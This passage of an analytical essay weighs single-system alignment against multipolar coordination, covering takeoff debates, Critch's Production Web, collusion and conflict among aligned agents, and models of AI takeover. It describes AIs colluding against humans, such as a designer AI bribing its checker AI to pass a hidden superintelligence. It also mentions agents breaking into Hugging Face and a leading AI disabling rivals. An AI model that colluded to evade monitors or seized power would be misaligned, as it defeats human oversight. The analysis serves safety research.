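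People who expected a slow takeoff still kept the focus, as did Byrnes in his answer to Addison, but this is only weak evidence that they were right. Hanson said that researchers in most fields ask for more money for their field, and that outsiders should not simply believe them. Dai answered that Christiano could have earned more elsewhere and was funding other people's alignment research himself. That makes greed an unlikely explanation, but people can also stay attached to a problem because they have already spent years on it.

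Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Dai was about whether money can replace time. Hanson believed that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources spent on it, so people could save now and spend heavily once they saw trouble coming. Dai replied that good researchers were scarcer than money, and that having one fewer researcher work on alignment today would not produce two more later. He also thought the safest methods might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century.

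Another commenter made a rough guess, based on software development, that output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By this formula, ten people working for twenty years get more done than a thousand people working for five, by 20 units to 15, even though the larger group puts in 25 times as many years of work. If alignment is like this, waiting loses a lot of progress even in a fairly slow takeoff. The same commenter thought alignment might instead depend on one insight that any small team could have, in which case a late surge of funding would pay for many more teams that might find it. Nobody in the discussion knew which comparison was better.

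### Which came first

If people began to say that alignment mattered at any takeoff speed only after they had lost the argument about foom, one might suspect them of looking for a new excuse. The dates partly support this suspicion.

Hanson said in 2019 that he had begun disputing foom with Yudkowsky more than a decade earlier. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists posts by Hanson on the subject from October 2009, June 2011 and February 2013. Later in 2013, Dai and Christiano discussed what would happen without an easy intelligence explosion, in the comments on Dai's post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*.

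Dai had assumed that such an explosion was easy because he was mainly addressing Yudkowsky. Without that assumption, he thought the chief danger was value drift, in which competition gradually fills the world with values that differ from people's current ones. He wrote that this "can only be prevented by building a singleton", a single power that dominates the world.

Dai expected AI to advance in spurts, each with a new kind of design. Careful developers would have to stop each time to work out how to control the new design, and could do little of this work beforehand. Less careful developers would go straight ahead. Suppose the two groups start with equal capital, their capital doubles every year, and each of ten new designs stops the careful group's growth for three months. The careful group falls two and a half years behind and ends up with about 15 per cent of the combined wealth. Dai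 concluded that people like himself and Christiano would own a smaller and smaller share of the future, even if nobody stole anything from them.

Christiano agreed that a single dominant power could help by blocking a dangerous technology, but thought the same was true of any dangerous technology, and that this was "a very far cry" from showing that nothing else would work. He believed people could build AIs that left their owners in control, without first settling the deepest questions in philosophy. He tentatively favoured anything that brought serious safety work forward twice as much as it brought AI forward.

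In the exchange, at least one prominent researcher defended alignment work without assuming foom, a year before *Superintelligence* and six years before Adamczewski described the shift. So the position was not devised to defend the field after most people had changed their minds. But Hanson had already been arguing against foom for about five years, so the exchange cannot show that the position came before his criticism.

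It also differs somewhat from the prerequisite argument. Dai wanted to prevent competition, and his picture of constantly changing designs was, if anything, a reason to doubt that early alignment research would help. Neither he nor Christiano based his case on the claim that many unaligned systems are as dangerous as one. Dai drafted his four reasons in August 2017 as a reply to Hanson, and Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why their story has only one AI came out in 2025. Most of the explicit arguments that don't depend on foom therefore came after the criticism, and some were direct answers to it. This timing makes it more likely that belief in foom caused the original focus, but it doesn't make the later arguments unsound.

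### How much a few extra years are worth

In 2025, commenters on MIRI's *The Problem* argued about whether it should have allowed for a slower takeoff. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that it treated AI as going from human level to vastly superhuman almost at once. He argued that if roughly human-level AIs were around for several years first, people could study them, use them for alignment research and have them help control stronger AIs. Everyone would also see far more clearly that AI was a huge deal. One of MIRI's defenders asked whether a three-year window would really change the conclusion. Shlegeris thought it would make the analysis much more complicated, and that an AI takeover ended up looking a third as likely. He still put the chance of a takeover at about 35 per cent.

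Someone who helped edit the piece replied that nobody could predict those three years well enough to rely on them. Most of the ways people might survive seemed far-fetched to this editor and likely to fail together, so aiming for a pause could be better. Yudkowsky made much the same point as Harms's asteroid analogy, using a dragon that somebody is raising in a city. Lessons from the baby dragon may not apply once it can burn the city down, whether it took a day or ten years to grow, and a hundred dragons with a hundred owners would present the same problem.

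Shlegeris accepted that people would have to take some risk at that point, but saw no argument that they would probably fail. After all, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If AIs start plotting long before they could win, people can catch them and test remedies. In the reverse case, people will have very capable helpers that are not yet plotting. The worst case is that AIs reach both levels at about the same time. This is much more likely in a fast takeoff, when they might cross in a week a gap that would otherwise take three years.

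This seems a better answer than the dragon allows for, though it depends on people noticing the plots and using the time well. A threefold reduction would cut a 90 per cent risk to 30 per cent. Shlegeris's figure is a personal judgement, but he was not the only one to think speed makes a large difference. The reviewer who found the old outlook in Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave a more than 50 per cent chance that some alarming event would significantly change AI policy, but said the chance would be more like 5 per cent if MIRI's version of foom were right.

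A slower takeoff strengthens the case for the next researcher to work on coordination only if AI systems that each do what their principals want can still cause a disaster together. If a disaster requires both alignment and coordination to fail, as Shah thought Critch's story did, coordination work becomes less valuable as alignment becomes less likely to fail. If either failure is enough by itself, coordination work becomes more valuable. The probability of disaster in that second case is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), where *a* and *c* are again the chances that alignment and coordination fail. Suppose a slower takeoff lowers *a* from 90 to 30 per cent without changing *c*. Cutting *c* by five percentage points would then reduce the risk of disaster by 3.5 points, compared with only half a point before, when unaligned AI would probably have caused a disaster anyway.

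## The case that aligned systems can still fail together

Critics of the focus on single systems mostly accept that people need to align each AI, but they deny that a world full of aligned AIs would necessarily be safe. Simple game theory shows that they are right, but it cannot show how often or how badly such a world would go wrong.

### Two loyal systems and a bad result

Suppose two companies fish the same bay, and each lets an AI system decide how much to catch. Each system can either limit its catch or fish as hard as possible. The table gives each company's yearly profit in millions, with the first company's profit first.

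| | Second company limits its catch | Second company fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **First company limits its catch** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First company fishes hard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first company's system works out what is best for its principal. If the other system limits its catch, fishing hard earns 5 instead of 3. If the other system fishes hard, fishing hard earns 1 instead of 0. Fishing hard earns more either way, and the second company's system reaches the same conclusion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company earns 1 when each could have earned 3.

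Both systems are aligned, because each chose what its principal would have chosen. An inspector who tested either one alone would find nothing to correct. Making the systems more loyal or more intelligent would not change the payoffs. A system that limited its catch for the good of the bay would be disloyal, because its principal would get nothing.

The companies do better only if something changes between them. If a regulator fines each company more than 2 million for fishing hard, limiting the catch becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The companies might also limit their catches without a regulator if they expect to go on fishing. Let *δ* be the probability that each year of fishing is followed by another, and suppose each system limits its catch until the other fishes hard, then fishes hard every year after that. Continuing to limit the catch is worth 3/(1 − *δ*)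 on average. Fishing hard is worth 5 now and 1 in each later year, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) on average. Limiting the catch is worth at least as much if *δ* is one half or more.

One counterexample is enough to prove that alignment is not sufficient. But someone can accept this counterexample and still expect aligned systems to arrange the fines and promises themselves, as the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman argued in different ways.

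### How one aligned system becomes many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger classified situations by the number of people delegating (the principals) and the number of AI systems, in that order. When a traveller asks one assistant to plan a holiday, the delegation is "single/single". If the traveller uses one AI for flights and another for hotels, it is single/multi. Tenants sharing one AI heating controller are multi/single. A road where different AIs drive cars for different owners is multi/multi, as is the bay.

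An institution counts as one principal if its members agree well enough for an AI to treat them as one person. Critch and Krueger left open when members agree that well, and their agreement may not last. The founders of a company might agree about everything until they own something extremely powerful, then discover they never settled what to do with it.

This is one of four reasons they gave for expecting single/single situations not to last. The other three are that outsiders will want a share in any system that affects them greatly, the creators can make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce what the system can do. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI, there will probably be pressure towards many principals, many AIs or both. Copying is also cheap, and Hammond and colleagues point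 out that a developer can spread the cost of training an AI over millions of copies.

If the thesis is right, solving single-system alignment will help cause the many-party problem. People who put off the second problem until they have solved the first may have very little time for it.

Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would cope. As a hopeful example, they mentioned the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also mentioned the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they blamed on automated trading by competing firms. Even a response as quick as the Montreal Protocol, which was fast for a treaty, would come too late to help with a crash that is over in minutes. They concluded that it would be wise to study multi/multi problems in technical detail before the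 world urgently needed solutions, and presented this as a value judgement, not a forecast.

### Who has a reason to pay

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch went further and advised researchers on where to work. He thought companies would pay for much of the research on making AI obedient and reliable, because they cannot sell products that ignore their users or break down in unfamiliar conditions. They have much less reason to pay for research on ways for many people and many AIs to live together. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said the most likely route to an existential catastrophe was through externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction.

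Suppose a hundred companies would each save $1 million a year if their AIs had a reliable way to make binding agreements, and that developing one would cost $5 million. Together they would save $100 million in the first year, but no company would recover the full cost by itself that year, and each would prefer to let another company pay. Funding research that might get them out of a prisoner's dilemma therefore poses a similar dilemma. Governments, universities and standards bodies pay some people to work on these problems, but Critch argues that the market will not supply much of this work.

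He rated ten research areas, each out of ten, on how much they would help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Teaching an AI a person's preferences and making AI reliable in changing conditions each scored 1. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, scored 7, and holding AI systems and their makers accountable scored 8. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

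Critch classed interpretability as single/single but also gave it 8, partly because rival institutions could cooperate more easily if they understood each other's systems. He gave only 2 to training several AIs together by trial and error, even though this is work on many agents, because he expected companies to use the results mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He most wanted research that would make good rules practicable. A company can easily resist a demand for fair AI if nobody knows how to build it, but less easily once somebody has shown how.

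The argument from incentives is strongest for faults that customers notice. A company has less reason to spend money on a fault that won't appear until its AI is far more powerful. Even a company with a strong incentive can fail. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but it didn't stop them. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, companies may spend a great deal on it and still fail. Critch's argument therefore gives the next researcher a reason to avoid the parts of alignment that ordinary product development will solve, but it doesn't establish how large those parts are.

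### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is Critch's answer to critics who wanted to know what a disaster without a culprit would look like. He tells several stories and calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process tends to continue even if somebody disturbs part of it, and it does not depend on who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even though the person at the front may change several times.

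The main story, the "Production Web", goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language skills with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that helps managers.
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff almost without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the others automate too.
3. Largely automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and other industries begin trading with each other. Together with robotic factories, they can soon produce almost anything without help from outside the web.
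4. One company builds software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown them what was going on.
6. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anybody. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet.
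7. People eventually realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories, which gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then described two versions of the story that differ in who is automated but end the same way. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the other, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

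The outcome is the same whichever company automates first, because any company can gain by automating. Suppose a hundred companies of equal size grow by 10 per cent a year, until one replaces its managers with automated systems and starts growing by 20 per cent. After about 53 years, it will be as large as the other 99 combined. If its owners rehire the managers after five years, any of the other 99 can still automate, so the owners have only delayed the result. A company that doubled in size every year would overtake the others combined in less than eight years.

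Critch compared competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat that returns a room to the same temperature whether someone opens a window or lights a fire. To change the outcome, people have to change the conditions under which companies compete, for instance by making full automation less profitable or by giving them a dependable way to agree on limits. He added that some robust processes are good, and he supported a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI, which might keep up with new technology better than any single agency could.

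Critch also told stories about fast takeoff, including the Flash War. In the fast version of the Production Web, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. By day 150, automated organisations that use the software have deals with almost every major company, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories. Critch took no position on how quickly this could happen. But he believed aligning or shutting down particular AIs or companies would not be enough to prevent such disasters, whether takeoff was slow or fast. His case for coordination, like the defenders' case for alignment, therefore does not depend on speed.

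The Production Web is weaker evidence for the critics than the fishing example in one respect, because its AIs are not clearly aligned. Critch wrote that the companies seem to maximise production, but that their true objectives are opaque and came from training that rewarded profitable habits. An AI that did what its board actually wanted might have warned the board at the sixth step, although a board under enough pressure might drop its own checks. In the discussion under the post, Critch said that each part of the web is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it carry on. This describes well how a disaster might happen without anyone stopping it, but better alignment might still prevent it.

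One reviewer valued the post enough to make everyone they mentored in alignment study it, but doubted its economics. Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but the reviewer objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The reviewer expected that more detailed stories could answer most of these doubts. A second reviewer agreed that dangers without a culprit exist, but thought the largest dangers come from AIs with their own goals and therefore considered the post a distraction.

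Critch also described a purer case in the discussion. Two cultures, A and B, both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a group arises that puts efficiency first, and its AIs do exactly what the group wants. The group makes A more productive, but so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to stop it. Once A threatens to dominate, B lets a similar group develop within its own culture. By the end, the people who cared most about human values have lost control in both cultures, even though no AI has disobeyed.

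In 2021, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent or less. These estimates show why he gave coordination more weight than most alignment researchers did. But they were one person's judgement, not derived from a model, and he made them when AI agents could do very little.

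### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Aligned AIs can fail together even without an automated economy. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

Miscoordination can happen even if there is only one principal. Suppose a fire service buys two firefighting drones from different manufacturers. When two fires break out, each drone flies to the larger one and leaves the smaller to the other. Both drones have the same goal as the fire service, but the smaller fire spreads because nobody gave them a common rule for dividing the work.

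As an example of conflict, suppose two companies dispute a debt of $100,000, and each has an AI negotiator with evidence the other has not seen. Each AI gives its own side a 70 per cent chance of winning in court, where each side would spend $15,000. The creditor's AI expects to gain $55,000 from a trial and will not settle for less. The debtor's AI expects a trial to cost $45,000 and will not pay more. The companies go to court and spend a total of $30,000 that a settlement would have saved. Private information is one of seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues identify, along with the difficulty of making promises that others can trust. Aligning either AI better with its company would not help, because the AIs lack a way to show each other their evidence and be believed.

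Collusion is different because the AIs' principals may welcome it. Suppose two shops let AIs set their prices. Each AI learns that the other immediately matches any price cut, so both keep prices high. The owners make more money and the customers pay more. A developer who tested either AI alone would see only a program that does its job well. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers do test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact.

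The payoffs in the bay also fit the shops, with high prices in place of small catches. The best result for both owners, 3 each, is now the one the public wants to prevent, so researchers cannot make the world safe just by making AIs better at cooperating. Critch also worried that AIs trained to work together very well might leave people out.

### "Not sufficient" and "not solvable"

Großmann argued in November 2026 that solving alignment would not be enough to make AI safe, and that nobody can solve it. The paper combines these claims, but they rest on different evidence, and the first is much better supported.

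The argument that aligning each AI isn't enough is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of AIs can be misaligned even if every member is aligned. Lightness doesn't compose either, since a thousand light bricks make a heavy wall. On this view, developers who align every AI in a group would still have to check the group as a whole, and then check how it affects courts, markets and governments.

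One of Großmann's examples is public offices, which rely on the fact that writing to them takes time and effort. Suppose a planning office can read 200 objections a week and usually receives 150. If AI assistants cut the work of writing an objection from an evening to a minute, the office might receive 5,000 in a week, which would take it 25 weeks to read. Every assistant would have faithfully helped its principal to object, but the office could no longer consider any objection properly.

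Other examples in the paper fit the claim less well. In one, a gang of hackers asks an AI a series of harmless-looking questions about an unfamiliar computer system and learns enough to break in. This requires only one AI and one malicious principal, so it shows that alignment does not prevent misuse, not that aligned systems fail together. In another example, a program sends police to areas where they have recorded crime. The police then record more crime there, and the program sends more of them. If the police wanted to send officers where crime is highest, the program is failing to do what they wanted.

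Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI models behaved worse than individual models, but acknowledges that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A defender of single-system alignment can therefore blame those results on leftover misalignment, but not the failure in the fishing example, where the companies' AIs are aligned by definition. The example shows that aligned systems can fail together, and experiments are needed to find out how common this is.

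Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can guarantee in general that a complex AI will meet its target in every situation. Some of the support comes from the theory of computation. Checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. No procedure can check programs in general and give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Großmann adds that monitors miss things, and that training relies on a limited number of examples and imperfect measures of what people want.

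Rare failures also add up. Critch had worked out how safe each use of an AI must be if people repeat it a million times. To be just 55 per cent sure that nothing terrible happens in any of them, people need each use to be about 99.99994 per cent safe, since

0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55.

These are good reasons not to expect a general guarantee, but "not solvable" sounds like a stronger claim. Großmann accepts that the results from computing theory describe the worst case and that people can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. An engineer may be able to prove that one program is safe if it was designed to be easy to check, even though no method works for all programs. An AI can also be aligned even if nobody can prove it. Engineers would accept far less than a guarantee for most products, although the sum above shows why they might not for an AI that could do irreversible harm.

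The two claims also lead to different advice. If alignment is necessary but not sufficient, people should keep working on it and do other things too. If it is necessary but unsolvable, they should not build very powerful AI at all. Großmann does not go that far, and still regards alignment research as an important way to reduce risk. The paper criticises MIRI for wanting to halt AI development until alignment is solved, as though people could solve it once and then carry on safely.

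Großmann wants society to prepare for harm continuously. Researchers would keep measuring how AI affects institutions after its release, people who deploy AI agents would remain responsible for what the agents do, and developers would work directly with any public office that the agents began to overwhelm. Großmann wants people to pay for this now, because waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures they already need. The advice holds even if alignment can be solved, because the planning office would still need a way to deal with 5,000 letters from perfectly aligned assistants.

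## Are many unaligned systems any safer than one?

The prerequisite argument starts with the claim that several powerful unaligned AIs endanger people as much as one does. Defenders of this claim have to explain why rival AIs would overcome their distrust and act together, rather than hold each other in check as some hope, and Yudkowsky has tried to do so.

### Twenty superintelligences and a bargain

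*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, addresses this question in points 34 and 35. In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and thinks the natural outcome is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

AIs with different goals can still gain from a deal. Suppose two AIs would each have an even chance of winning a war over the world's resources, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. Each can expect 40 per cent of the original resources if they fight, and 50 per cent if they agree to an even split. They could also gain from an alliance against people, because an AI that expects people to switch it off would rather have half the world, or even a small chance of the whole, than nothing. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals, such as one that wants to make paperclips and one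 that wants to destroy them, would have nothing to bargain over.

The AIs may not trust each other, since each might break the deal once people were out of the way. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to solve this problem by reasoning about each other's code to check whether their promises are genuine. People cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot join a deal that depends on such checks.

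Point 35 is about using AIs to watch each other. Suppose developers ask one AI to design some advanced technology and another to check the design for hidden dangers. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. The checker verifies the commitment and approves the design, even though the designer may not know that the checker wants paperclips.

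Yudkowsky offers a simpler version for readers who find such commitments far-fetched. The designer hides in its design a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker can see this, but people cannot. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent AIs can probably behave "as a single agent", in which case having twenty of them is no safer than having one.

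### How much the bargain asks of the AIs

To gain from a deal, an AI only needs to prefer more resources to fewer, or running to being switched off. An AI made of half-learned habits could have preferences like that.

An AI can rely on a partner's promise about the distant future only if it knows what the partner will want by then. A utility maximizer has a reason to keep its goals fixed, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. But an AI whose goals change as it learns might sincerely make a promise and break it a year later, and reading its code beforehand would not reveal what it will learn.

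*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes one way to seal the bargain. The AIs jointly build a successor and hand it everything they have. Its goal is a weighted sum of theirs,

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where each *U* on the right is one AI's utility function and each *w* is the weight that AI has negotiated. This only makes sense if every AI has something like a utility function and can write it down exactly. The AIs would also have to know how to make the successor pursue *U*, which means they would have to solve the alignment problem that had defeated people. A vastly superhuman AI might manage that. The first AIs able to threaten people might not, and they would then have much the same reason as people to be afraid of building the successor.

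Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would also leave people out of their negotiations only if none of them cared enough about people to represent them, whether or not the AIs are utility maximizers. An AI that could check the other AIs' promises could also negotiate for people if it cared about them. Assuming that none would care is fair in an argument about unaligned AIs, but the actual multipolar world might contain a few aligned ones.

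### How the weak get left out

The *Common-Sense Case* also argues that unaligned AIs could work together without reading each other's code or merging their goals. Powerful parties often join in exploiting weaker ones even when they hate each other, as rival colonial nations did. According to the post, this happens because the powerful can talk to each other faster and more fully than to the weak, so they have more chances to protect their interests while a deal is being negotiated.

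In the post's story, two industrial nations want a tribe's land. The nations are old enemies and have nothing in particular against the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to show one nation where the resources are and to lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet several times before the next meeting with the tribe. The first nation hints at the offer to win a concession on something else. The second guesses what is going on and makes a better offer, which the tribe never hears about and could not match. The two nations divide the land between them.

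This is a problem for anyone who hopes that rivalry between AIs will protect people. Wu (2022) suggested in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that an AI might stop a competitor from exterminating humanity if the extermination would help the competitor more than it helped the first AI. But in the tribe's story, the competitor gives the protector something in return for standing aside.

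The weaker argument doesn't depend on AIs being utility maximizers, or even superintelligent, but it shows only that people would bargain from a bad position. Oligarchs exploit the poor without exterminating them, and many colonised peoples survived, though often after terrible losses. For many unaligned AIs to be *as* dangerous as one, they would also have to gain more by getting rid of people, or by taking everything people need, than by leaving them something.

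### AIs that check each other

Eric Drexler thought AI researchers had been far too quick to assume that superintelligent AIs would collude. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that studies of superintelligence usually imagine it as a mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed that people use advanced AI as a collection of services instead. Some AIs would suggest plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and more AIs would carry it out in small steps while others monitored the work.

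According to Drexler, collusion is harder when many AIs have to take part and a single defector can ruin it. It is also harder when the AIs have different histories and objectives, can communicate only through narrow channels, make one decision instead of a long series, and know little about their situation. Developers have ordinary reasons to arrange most of this anyway. A company that wants good answers will ask several different systems and have others look for mistakes.

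Suppose twenty AIs check a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the danger. The chance that all twenty keep quiet is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so people get a warning about 88 per cent of the time. They need only one honest checker, provided they can recognise a true warning. That is easy if the warning points to a line of code that crashes a program, but much harder if it concerns the effects of a new technology over thirty years and the other nineteen AIs argue persuasively that the warning is wrong.

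Drexler challenges the prerequisite argument more directly than Critch or Hammond and colleagues do. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he calls the alignment of superintelligent entities "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety, and he objects to the idea that people need a breakthrough in alignment before they can use very capable AI safely. He still considers further progress on alignment extremely important, partly because better-aligned AI is more useful, and he wants to use whatever imperfect alignment the individual systems have.

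On the narrow question of whether collusion is inevitable, Drexler has the stronger argument, because he needs only one arrangement that prevents it, while his opponents have to show that none would. It is less clear that people would use such an arrangement. If a company instead gives one powerful agent free access to the internet, the arrangement protects neither the company nor others. Drexler answers that people should use AIs kept in check this way to build strong defences before anybody releases something dangerous. That requires careful developers to reach the necessary level of ability first or persuade the others to wait, so the proposal replaces part of the alignment problem with a coordination problem.

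### Law, trade and rival rulers

Hanson would rely on ordinary institutions to control even AIs that wanted very different things from people. *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with foreigners who do not share their values. *Prefer Law To Values* compares a future with vastly more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. They can hope for this if the locals use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves".

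If Hanson is right, many unaligned AIs are safer than one. Twenty AIs of similar strength have a use for a law that protects property, and that law might protect people too. A single ruling AI has no use for such a law because it has no equals.

The author of *Might law save us from uncaring AI* doubted this at first and then came partly round to it. At first glance, the post notes, a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever

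*V* − *C* > *P*,

where *V* is the value of the property to the AI, *C* is the cost of taking it, and *P* is the value of whatever the person would produce with it. Suppose an AI could make $1,000 a year from a field, taking the field would cost it $50, and the farmer would grow food worth $200 to it. The AI takes the field. As AIs become more capable, *V* rises and *P* barely changes, so people have to rely on *C*. If robbing one farmer made every other AI fear for its own property, and their reaction cost the robber $900, the field would be safe.

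People are safe only if AIs cannot easily distinguish attacks on human property from attacks on property in general. Past legal systems often made that kind of distinction. In many countries, the same laws that protected citizens' property and enforced their contracts also let them own slaves. AIs that negotiate constantly with each other and only occasionally with people could well agree on a law that protects only AIs.

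Greed might also restrain an AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, used a simple model to argue that a greedy superintelligence would stop short of taking everything "under surprisingly weak conditions". The model draws on the idea that a ruler who takes a share of everything produced loses income by ruining the producers, which could restrain even a single AI. It also draws on competition between jurisdictions, which requires several AIs. If one AI takes 60 per cent of what its subjects produce and its neighbour takes 50, people have a reason to move, and the first AI has a reason to take less. Both ideas assume that people produce something worth taking, so they offer little protection once machines can do all the same work for less than it costs to feed a person.

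People could also try to change the incentives beforehand. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that today's law will probably trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by destroying or disabling the other. It recommends letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue when they are harmed, so that both sides can gain from many small trades. Such a law would have to take effect while people could still offer enough for AIs to want to trade.

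### One aligned system in ten

The arguments so far assume that every AI is unaligned. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. A world with one AI then has a 10 per cent chance of being ruled by an aligned one, while in a world with a great many AIs, about a tenth of them are aligned.

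Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively preferred the second world. They thought people might survive if a critical mass of the AIs, even a minority, were aligned. They also thought people might have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. A reader of the *Common-Sense Case* similarly expected partly aligned AIs to find each other and form an alliance, while the rest, sharing only enemies, formed a weaker one.

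Whether this works depends on how many aligned AIs people need, and on whether each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. With twenty independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

The table gives the chances for other requirements and compares them with the chances if the twenty AIs were either all aligned or all unaligned.

| Aligned AIs that people need, out of twenty | Chance if the AIs are independent | Chance if all share one fate |
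|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 88% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 61% | 10% |
| At least 4 | 13% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 4% | 10% |
| At least 11 (a majority) | Less than one in a million | 10% |
| All 20 | One in 100 billion billion | 10% |

With a single AI, people would also have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. So in this example, twenty independent AIs are safer than one if people need four aligned ones, but more dangerous if they need five. With thousands of independent AIs, the aligned share would almost certainly be very close to 10 per cent. People would then be nearly certain to survive if they needed 5 per cent of the AIs on their side, and nearly certain to lose if they needed 15 per cent.

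How many aligned AIs people need depends on what those AIs have to do. One may be enough to warn people of a plot, as in Drexler's proposal. Winning a war against the unaligned AIs might take something closer to a majority. And if any one unaligned AI could release a disease that killed everybody, whatever the other AIs did, people would need all twenty to be aligned. So the prerequisite argument's opening claim could be wrong in either direction, since many AIs may be much safer than one or much more dangerous.

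Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worried that AIs might fight long wars with each other and kill human bystanders, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accepted that if such wars were likely enough, people might do better to gamble once on a single AI.

Most of their paper asks whether power would stay divided at all. In their simplest model, the leading AI tries to disable its nearest rival before the rival can protect itself. Let *A* be the time the leader needs to prepare its attack, *D* the time the rival needs to prepare its defence, and *L* the rival's lag behind the leader. The leader ends up alone if

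*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the lag is about 60 days, and the attack takes about 6 days and the defence about 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag is about 15 days and the attack takes about 30, the leader's chance of winning falls to roughly 0.3 per cent. The length of the takeoff cancels out of the formula because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. On this model, a slow takeoff would not keep power divided if the leader was a year ahead and could prepare its attack in a week. Only one of the twenty AIs would then hold power, and people would be back to a single 10 per cent chance.

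### Whether AIs succeed or fail together

Some alignment researchers expect the powerful AIs of a given period to be either all aligned or all misaligned. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of somebody else's. A company or government that trains its own will probably imitate what has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could then inherit its faults. And if nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, every developer may fail for the same reason.

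Other researchers agree that the AIs will have similar designs but doubt that they will be equally well aligned. Companies train the same basic model further for different jobs, and a model trained to negotiate contracts may pick up different habits from one trained to tutor children. Some developers will take more care than others. Someone who obtains an aligned model could also make it misaligned by retraining it, on purpose or by accident.

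The twenty AIs' outcomes may be partly correlated. Suppose four developers each make five of the AIs, and each developer's AIs are either all aligned or all unaligned. If each developer independently has the same 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least some AIs are aligned is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent, and the chance that most are is about 0.4 per cent. Having several developers still helps if people need only one aligned group of AIs, but it helps much less than having twenty independent AIs would.

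Correlation between AIs can sometimes help people. If people need a majority of AIs on their side, their chance rises from less than one in a million to 10 per cent when the AIs are either all aligned or all unaligned. Correlation also gives defenders of single-system alignment a better argument than the claim that unaligned AIs always combine. If later AIs will mostly copy the first successful one, whether it is aligned will largely determine whether they are, even if takeoff lasts for decades and no AI ever rules the world. Similarity between AIs could then replace sudden takeoff as the reason for much of the concern with one system.

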